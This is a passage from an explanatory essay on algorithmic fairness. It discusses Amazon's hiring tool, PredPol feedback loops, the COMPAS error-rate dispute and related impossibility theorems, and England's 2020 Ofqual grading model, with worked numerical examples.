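The researchers estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband, then simulated officers searching only half of these people, using different thresholds for the two groups. By changing the thresholds, they raised the Black share of the simulated searches from 80% to 95%. They then trained the three kinds of model and counted the Black people with scores in the top half. As the simulated prejudice increased, this number fell for the model trained on search results and rose for the other two.

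So the reversal can occur with realistic inputs and a limited number of records. But the exercise can't show whether a model trained on New York's actual searches would have inherited bias or reversed it, because the prejudice was simulated and a real officer had already searched everyone in the data.

### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known hiring case looks like an example of inherited bias. Starting in 2014, a team at Amazon built software that rated job applicants from one to five stars (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Reuters). The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognize about 50,000 terms from résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

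By 2015 Amazon had realized that its software's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software penalized résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the software to ignore the terms it had found, but the software could still use other substitutes for gender.

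The large number of men among the applicants does not by itself explain the penalty. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. Because the hiring rates are equal, they would not lead a model that predicts who gets hired to favor men. But software that looks for résumés resembling those of the 100 people hired will favor men, because 80 of the 100 are men. A model that predicts hiring will also favor men if managers have hired women at a lower rate.

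Goodman argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that software searching for résumés like those in its training data will almost inevitably reproduce the existing workforce. This is plausible, but Dastin does not report what the models predicted. If they had predicted how well employees performed, prejudice among past managers might have led the models to favour women.

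Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random, so this was not a clear case of a model that fitted its data well. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

### Patrols that create their own records

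A model can also influence the records on which its developers will later train it. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to choose where officers should patrol. PredPol, one of the most widely studied systems, divides a city into boxes 500 feet wide and predicts a crime rate for each one. Its published formula, based on models of earthquake aftershocks, is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

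μ is the box's usual rate, and each past incident, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises the predicted rate. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a new incident adds 0.03 incidents a day at first and 0.011 ten days later. The formula doesn't use race, but it treats every recorded incident as a crime and unrecorded crimes as if they never happened, much as the search model counted unsearched people as innocent.

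Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug use with drug arrests in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve* (2016). They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Drug use appeared widespread across the city, but the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and non-white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

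Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug-crime records for each day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents' neighbourhoods roughly twice as often as to white residents' neighbourhoods, and to those of residents of other races 1.5 times as often. The survey suggested that these groups used drugs at similar rates.

In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these discoveries to the records. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted areas grew over the year. Because they chose the 20% figure themselves, the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work, not how strong it was in Oakland.

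### Why the loop can run away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn of balls. A department has one officer and two areas, A and B, and it works as follows:

1. The urn starts with one ball for each past incident, marked with the area where it happened.
2. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back.
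3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, the department adds another ball for that area.

Suppose the areas have the same crime rate. Each area's share of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and luck. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every possible split is equally likely in the long run, so the department never learns that the crime rates are the same.

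If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the department will eventually send all its patrols to area B. With equal numbers of balls in the urn, 1,000 days of patrols would find about 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, so A would supply 47.6% of the new balls, which matches its true share of the crime. But once A has only 47.6% of the balls, it also gets 47.6% of the patrols, and its share of new balls falls to 45.2%. The small difference in crime now counts twice, because B gets more patrols and each patrol there is more likely to find crime. A's share of new balls is always lower than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps shrinking towards zero.

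This result describes the very long run. If the department keeps every record, the number of balls for A grows as the number for B raised to the power 10/11. Ignoring chance, the number for B would have to become about 30 billion times larger before A's share fell from 50% to 10%. A's share falls much faster if the crime rates are further apart or if old records expire.

Ensign and colleagues simulated such a case with the Oakland data, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in the area with the most police records and 2.82 in the area with the second most. A department that matched patrols to crime would send 56.7% of them to the first area. The simulated department ended up sending all of them there within 1,000 days. The same happened when they compared the first area, which had 609 past incidents in the records, with a randomly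 chosen one that had 7 but an estimated 2.36 new ones a day.

### How much crime do the police discover?

PredPol objected that it doesn't predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods (Mic, *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The Markup (2021), a news organisation that analysed PredPol's actual predictions, also notes that the Oakland study did not use any predictions from the company.

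Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human rights research group where the work was done. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. The records included reports that did not lead to an arrest, and about 65% of the incidents involved possession, so users' homes are a reasonable guide to where the offences occur. She argued that any police records will be distorted if patrols or reporting rates vary between neighbourhoods.

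But the loop itself is weaker if most records come from residents, who can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues include this in their urn model. Let d be the weight on crimes that officers discover and 1 − d the weight on crimes that residents report. If both sources reflect the true rates λ_A and λ_B, A's share of the balls, x, settles where

x = λ_A[dx + (1 − d)] / (λ_A[dx + (1 − d)] + λ_B[d(1 − x) + (1 − d)]).

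For the two Oakland areas with the most records, this gives the following shares.

| Weight on crimes that officers discover | Share of patrols sent to the first area |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 6% | 56.9% |
| 0% | 56.7% |

The 6% row is the most relevant to crime in general. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, while officers at the scene report about 6%. By this formula, the loop would hardly matter for burglary but could be severe for drug possession, which rarely has a victim who calls the police.

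The urn model may understate the feedback loop, however. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm, its predictions varied widely between runs and seemed prone to runaway feedback even when residents reported many incidents. They could stop the loop by discarding a larger share of the incidents police discovered in heavily patrolled areas, which corrects the inputs without changing the algorithm.

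Resident reports can also bias a model's predictions without a feedback loop. Suppose one district has 100 crimes and residents report 20% of them, while another has 60 crimes and residents report half. The police will record 20 crimes in the first district and 30 in the second, so a model trained on those records will send patrols to the safer district. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, found this pattern in a simulation based on crime and reporting surveys from Bogotá. The model predicted too few hot spots in districts with a lot of crime but little reporting, and too many in districts where people reported more.

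This distortion does not necessarily send more police to Black neighbourhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. The distortion is also hard to correct, because few cities survey victims in enough detail to estimate local reporting rates. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose records differ from those of similar areas, but warns that these differences do not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

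### Evidence from real patrols

The simulations by Lum and Isaac and by Ensign and colleagues leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, an area may have fewer recorded crimes after the police arrive, which would weaken the loop. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a general problem with training data, that a decision can change the outcome as well as determine whether anyone records it. In a trial in Pittsburgh that Akpinar and colleagues cite, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots, and officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that predictive policing reduced crime.

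Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, used a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol, which came at random from either a human analyst or an algorithm that predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

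This is useful evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts did. It doesn't show that either method was fair, and the study didn't measure stops or searches. The study also provides little evidence about long-term feedback, because the two methods alternated within the same divisions and any gradual distortion of the records could have affected both. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

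In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) examined what happened inside the boxes that officers were sent to patrol in an American jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to choose the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare places that officers were told to patrol with similar places that they were not.

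Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, but increased racial disparities in arrests. The disparity for serious violent crime grew because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people rose. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the software uses. Patrols that prevent burglaries lower an area's predicted risk, while patrols that uncover more minor offences raise it.

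A city that stops using predictive policing software may still have a feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting rates. Both approaches produced feedback. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five.

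Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol nevertheless amplified bias faster, so its advantage might not last. But in most settings, the racial gap in police presence grew fastest under the hot-spot method that used only a month of records. When the algorithms used records of all crimes, some simulations gradually moved patrols towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found for drug crime in Oakland.

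## Can one score pass every test of fairness?

In the student example at the start, a flag meant the same thing in both groups, but group B's false positive rate was four times group A's. In 2016, a similar pattern started a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers who studied the dispute proved that several reasonable tests of fairness conflict whenever groups have different base rates and predictions are imperfect.

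### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), the company Northpointe derived the scores from 137 questions, which were answered by defendants or from their criminal records. Northpointe did not use race and kept the calculations secret. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used them mainly to decide which defendants to release before trial.

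ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people and matched them to later criminal records. The companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counts a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table covers the Black and white defendants with two years of records.

| | Black, reoffended | Black, did not | White, reoffended | White, did not |
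|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Not flagged | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

ProPublica's main complaint was that COMPAS's error rates differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, it failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

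Northpointe replied by comparing how often flagged defendants in each group reoffended. Among those flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants did, so a flag meant about the same thing for both groups. Reoffending rates were also similar among defendants with the same score. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

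ProPublica answered that the test might serve judges well but looked very different to the defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals. Both sides had calculated correctly. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend is concerned with his chance of being flagged.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the pattern with one equation. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, so that pN of them reoffend. If the false negative rate is FNR, the model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For each flagged person who reoffends, there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged people who do not. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly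 flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50% and 25%. In both groups, 60% of the people the model flags reoffend, and the model misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
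| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% |

The first group has twice as many wrong flags as the second, even though it has fewer innocent people. This can happen even if nobody treats the groups differently.

The developers could close the gap in false positive rates, but only by making the score worse by another measure. If they cut the first group's rate to 13% and kept the share of its flagged members who reoffend at 60%, they could flag only 167 people and would miss 80% of the group's reoffenders. If they instead raised the second group's rate to 40% and still caught 60% of its reoffenders, they would flag 150 reoffenders and 300 people who would not reoffend. Then 33% of flagged people in the second group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the first.

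In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova estimated that equalizing the false positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable would raise the share of Black reoffenders missed from 28% to about 70%. She thought it might be better in some cases to let the reliability of flags differ. If Black defendants had the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, the equation implies that about 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants.

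In the equation, the difference in base rates accounts for only part of the gap. Black defendants' false positive rate was 1.9 times that of white defendants. The difference in base rates multiplies the ratio by 1.63. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which multiplies it by 1.38. Flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which lowers the ratio by multiplying it by 0.85. Chouldechova found that large gaps remained at a cutoff of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cutoff that some critics thought was too low.

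The equation also helps to gauge the effect of a mistake in ProPublica's data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way ProPublica built its dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly affects the error rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. But it inflates the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. With the corrected base rate and the same error rates, that share falls from 61% to about 52%.

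### The same conflict for scores

A flag is a crude summary of a ten-point score, so one might hope that the conflict would disappear if courts used the full score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They considered three conditions for a score that gives each person a probability:

- In each group, the score matches the share of people who reoffend. Of the people given 0.3, for example, 30% do so.
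- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The proof is short. By the first condition, the scores in a group must add up to the number of people who reoffend. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For the two groups of 1,000 above, this gives

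500x + 500y = 500 and 750x + 250y = 250.

Dividing the equations by 500 and 250 gives x + y = 1 and 3x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who reoffends must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. One is to give everybody the same score, which is fair by all three conditions but useless for deciding whom to release.

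The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of judges who estimated risks by hand would face the same conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a later proof that equal error rates are incompatible even with a weaker form of calibration.

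### The case against equal error rates

If a score cannot pass every test, some of the tests may be wrong. Corbett-Davies, Goel and several co-authors argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unfairness and that equalizing them can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

They start from the simple rule of detaining everyone whose risk is above one common threshold. If society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and each defendant has a risk of either 10% or 40%.

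| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk (released) | 800 | 400 |
| People with a 40% risk (detained) | 200 | 600 |
| Detained people who would not have offended | 120 | 360 |
| All people who would not have offended | 840 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 50% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk the same way, but the false positive rates differ widely because more of group B is above the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but an error rate also averages in people far from it.

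To lower group B's rate to 14%, the court would have to release 429 higher-risk members of group B, and about 171 of them would commit a violent crime. People who commit violent crimes usually know their victims, so many of the victims would probably also belong to group B. The court could instead raise group A's rate to 50% by jailing 333 people with a risk of only 10%, but this would help nobody in group B.

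Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated the effect in Broward County. They trained their own model of violent reoffending, which did not use race, and simulated detaining the riskiest 30% of defendants. Among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, a single threshold would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equalizing these rates would require different thresholds for the two groups. About 14% of the people in jail would then be relatively low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 7%. A court would also sometimes release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one, which is hard to justify under American constitutional law.

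Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that a developer can equalize false positive rates by making predictions worse. They started with a model that ranked Black and white defendants by risk about equally well. Given one Black defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it scored the reoffender higher 76% of the time. They then gradually removed information about Black defendants, which moved these defendants' scores towards the group's average and below the 25% threshold for detention. By the time the two groups' false positive rates were equal, the model ranked such pairs correctly only 57% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, so the Black defendants still in jail were there largely by chance.

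The rate can also fall without helping anyone. Suppose the police start arresting people in group B for minor drug offences, and the court releases all of them because they pose little risk of violence. If this adds 720 defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, group B's false positive rate falls from 50% to 25%, although the court still detains the same 360 innocent people.

These arguments matter outside universities because legislators have considered requiring equal error rates. In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues mention a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required such equality for pretrial risk scores.

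### What the error rates still measure

The case against equal error rates is convincing as a warning about diagnosis. A gap of the size ProPublica found does not establish that COMPAS held Black defendants to a different standard. But the gap still describes who suffers from the mistakes. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged people a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then

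(longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (difference in false positive rates).

If every flagged defendant spent 30 days in jail and everyone else went home, the average jail time would be 13.5 days for Black defendants who would not reoffend and 7 days for white defendants who would not reoffend. These averages would be the same whether the gap came from base rates, a bad model or prejudice.

More serious criminal records do not fully explain the gap either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

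The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes another way to compare groups, proposed by Babic and Johnson King. They look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group. In the COMPAS data, the ratio was about 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. But the ratio also depends on the distribution of risk. In the example with a common threshold, it is 1.5 in group A and 9 in group B. Babic and Johnson King treat a difference only as initial, rebuttable evidence of unfairness.

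The most important error to address also depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs a calibrated score.

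Courts can also reduce the harm without settling the argument over fairness. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues point out that courts could raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. In both groups, the first change would reduce the number of false positives and the second would make them less harmful.

### Is calibration enough?

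Northpointe's defence also has limits, as some critics of equal error rates point out. Suppose 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. An official who wants to free all the white defendants uses Black defendants' records to give them scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are perfectly calibrated and the court applies the same threshold to everyone, yet it detains only Black defendants.

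Redlining worked in much the same way, because lenders ignored applicants' individual finances. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had deliberately designed a risk score this way, but a developer could produce the same effect by carelessly leaving out useful information. An outsider who sees only the scores and the outcomes cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate or careless.

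A score that is calibrated for one pair of groups may be miscalibrated for another. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. The remedy in this case is to give the model more information about the defendant, including her sex, as Wisconsin does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu objects more generally that everybody belongs to many groups and no imperfect score can be calibrated for all of them. Hu therefore rejects the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing whatever group a person belongs to.

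### Does better information ease the conflict?

Perfect prediction would remove the conflict, so better prediction might at least reduce it. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that in one sense it must. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population,

miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group share.

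Imbalance here means the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. The "difference in group share" is one group's share of the people for whom the outcome occurs, minus its share of everyone else. Both terms on the left are weighted sums, with the most weight where the two groups overlap.

In the student example from the first section, the mean squared error was 0.15. Group B made up 67% of the students who left and 43% of those who stayed, a difference of 0.24, so the right-hand side is about 0.036. Because the score was calibrated in each group, all of that 0.036 had to appear as imbalance. Group B's average score was 0.15 higher than group A's, both among students who stayed and among those who left. In a calibrated model with a third of the squared error, those gaps would average 0.05.

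A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and a correction that reduces accuracy increases total unfairness. But the total is a net figure, and unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other, so a smaller total does not guarantee that the particular gap someone cares about has shrunk.

Di Bello and Gong examined this in a simulation in *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*. As they gave the model richer information about each person, accuracy improved and flags became more equally reliable across groups, but error rates did not follow the same pattern. This is compatible with the identity, because a model that gives everyone the same score and a perfect model both have no gap in error rates, while the models in between usually do, so the gap can grow before it shrinks. They conclude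 that equal error rates deserve relatively little weight. They also warn that adding inputs has practical limits, because a model with many inputs and too few records will learn accidental patterns.

Other researchers have looked for ways around the theorem by changing its conditions, and two recent papers collect their results. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a proof that a calibrated score can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates, because the two requirements apply at different stages. It also shows that equal error rates and equally reliable flags can coexist if people change their behaviour in response to the rule, since base rates are then no longer fixed. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models met several measures at once if small gaps were allowed. How reassuring this is depends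 on how far apart the base rates are and on what counts as a small gap. In Broward County, giving Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants would have left an 11-point gap in the reliability of flags.

### Was the score accurate about crime?

Everything so far has treated a new arrest as if it were a new crime. Many people who reoffend are not caught, and they appear in the records as people who did not reoffend. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

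If the police are equally likely to catch reoffenders in both groups, the records understate crime in the same proportion for each. If not, a score that is calibrated for arrests will be miscalibrated for crime. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups get the same score, and the police later arrest 40 in each. If the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in group B but only 50% in group A, then 50 people in group B and 80 in group A actually reoffended. The check that Northpointe relied on would find nothing wrong, although the score greatly overstates group B's risk compared with group A's. (If the police caught fewer reoffenders in group B, the error would run the other way.)

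The same problem affects ProPublica's argument, because some of the "false positives" were people who reoffended but were not arrested. It also affects the explanation based on base rates, because some of the difference between 51% and 39% could come from where the police patrol and whom they stop, as with the drug arrests in Oakland.

The problem is probably smaller for violent crime. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues cite research finding that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' reports and people's accounts of their own offending. But ProPublica's best-known figures concern the general COMPAS score, for which even a misdemeanour such as driving with an expired licence could count as reoffending. Arrests for minor offences depend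 most on police discretion, so the evidence that this score predicted crimes equally accurately for Black and white defendants is much weaker than the evidence that it predicted arrests equally accurately.

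## Why can a score that fits the data still be unacceptable?

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. About 275,000 students were due to take A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. The exam regulator, Ofqual, chose a statistical model to estimate the grades they would have achieved. The model did fairly well in tests, and Ofqual found no evidence that it had introduced bias, but the government abandoned the model four days after students received their results.

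### How the model produced grades

For each subject, Ofqual asked teachers to give the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students within each grade (Ofqual, 2020, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*).

The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students with cautious teachers. Earlier research had found that about half of teachers' estimates were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. But teachers were good at ranking their own students, so Ofqual relied mainly on those rankings.

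For each subject in each school, the model worked as follows:

1. It calculated the share of the school's past students who had achieved each grade.
2. It used national data to estimate how students with similar earlier exam results usually do, both for the past students and for the current ones.
3. It adjusted the school's past shares by the difference between those two estimates.
4. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

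For any one grade, the third step is

predicted share = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share of past students who got the grade, p and q are the shares the national data predict for the past and current students, and r is the share of current students whose earlier results are on file. Suppose 10% of a school's past students in history got an A*, the national data predict 12% for them and 17% for the current students, and every current student's earlier results are on file. The predicted share is then 15%, so in a class of 20 the top three students get an A*, whatever grades their teachers proposed.

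The model gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, counting current and past entries, because no statistical model can reliably predict results for so few people. This was sensible, but it let students in small classes benefit from their teachers' optimism. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools (state schools that don't select by ability).

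### How accurate were the grades?

Ofqual and outside experts compared several models by using them to predict results from earlier years. Ofqual chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting students with legally protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability. It also considered how easy each model was for the four exam boards to apply and for schools to understand.

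When Ofqual tested the approach on 2019 results, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. But universities usually ask for specific grades, so a student can lose a place because of a one-grade error. The figures also left out schools with fewer than 10 entries in a subject. And teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual could not measure how much mistakes in the rankings would matter.

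The final grades were within one grade of the teachers' grades in 96.4% of cases, and about 39% were lower than the teachers'. Ofqual also found that its adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups. Compared with the teachers' grades, the share of results at C or above fell by 10.4 percentage points for the poorest group and 8.3 points for the richest.

Students received their results on 13 August and protested. Many objected that their grades depended on how other people at their school had done. Nobody had discovered that the model was less accurate than Ofqual believed, but on 17 August the government and Ofqual announced that each student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's grade, so national results were at least as high as the ones Ofqual had earlier called implausible.

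### Judged on other people's results

Suppose no student at a school has recently got an A* in chemistry, and the current students' earlier results are similar to those of previous students. The model then predicts no A* grades, so the best chemist in the class can't get one, whatever she has done. If only two in a hundred top students at schools like this would have earned an A*, the model is right 98% of the time. It is wrong about those two because it has no information that would distinguish them from the rest.

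A common moral argument is that people should be judged on their own conduct. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every prediction. A doctor prescribing a drug relies on how it worked for other patients, and a teacher estimating a grade compares the student with earlier students. The argument is more convincing when a decision is meant to recognize what someone has done, as grades and punishments are. Few people would have objected if universities had used the same forecasts to plan how many rooms they needed.

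Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, raises a similar objection to jailing defendants before trial because of their predicted risk. Such detention arguably fails to respect people as responsible agents, because it aims to prevent a future crime rather than punish a past one. The objection would still apply if COMPAS, the criminal risk score, had equal error rates for Black and white defendants. But judges considered defendants' future behaviour before courts had risk scores, so the objection is mainly to detaining people for what they might do, whether the prediction comes from a judge or a score.

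Students can replace a forecast with their own performance if they get to take the exam. Ofqual offered exams that autumn, but a student who had lost a university place in August would have had to wait.

### Building on an earlier wrong

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that if an injustice has left someone worse off, other people have a reason not to use its effects to make that person even worse off. She calls doing so compounding injustice. The American health score is a good example, because it turned past underspending on Black patients into a reason to give them less extra care. In England, if years of poor funding had lowered a school's results, the model would have passed some of that disadvantage on to its 2020 students.

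But an ordinary exam can do the same. A student who has been badly taught will probably get a lower mark, and few people think the examiner should ignore their mistakes. Ignoring the effects of an injustice can also harm its victims. If discrimination at work has left someone able to repay only £200 a month, a loan with monthly payments of £400 would harm them because they couldn't keep up the payments.

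Hellman's argument therefore gives a reason that must be weighed against others. It is strong when a decision withholds something valuable and the decision-maker could easily use a better measure. Both were true of the health score, whose target researchers could change with little loss of predictive accuracy.

It is harder to say how much one organisation should do about a wrong that others committed. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in selected neighbourhoods, which it said it chose based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan cites an investigation which found that the service covered over twice as large a share of white residents as of Black residents. He thinks that choosing purely to minimize cost is unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities. But he doubts that scholars can settle how large a gap is acceptable or how much of it Amazon should remedy, and thinks the public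 has to decide through democratic politics.

### Predictions that help to cause the outcome

A prediction can also come true partly because someone acted on it. Suppose two groups of borrowers are identical. In each, 10% default if the interest rate is 8%, and 16% default if it is 20%, because the higher payments are harder to meet. A lender wrongly believes that group B is riskier, so it charges group B 20% and group A 8%. The lender will then record default rates of 10% in group A and 16% in group B.

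A model trained on these records will fit them and also do well on held-out records. Its scores will seem to justify the higher rate. If the lender charged everyone 8%, the difference would disappear, but the lender can't learn this from the records because nobody in group B has ever paid the lower rate.

Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. If a university correctly predicts that, without help, 60% of a group of students will leave, and tutoring then halves that figure, 30% will leave. The prediction will look twice as high as it should have been, even though it was correct and helped the university choose whom to tutor.

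The lender could test whether this argument applies to its score by offering the lower rate to a random sample of group B and seeing how many default. The argument has little force when the outcome is already fixed, as when a tax agency predicts errors in returns already filed, though audits might still influence later returns.

### Would people decide better without the score?

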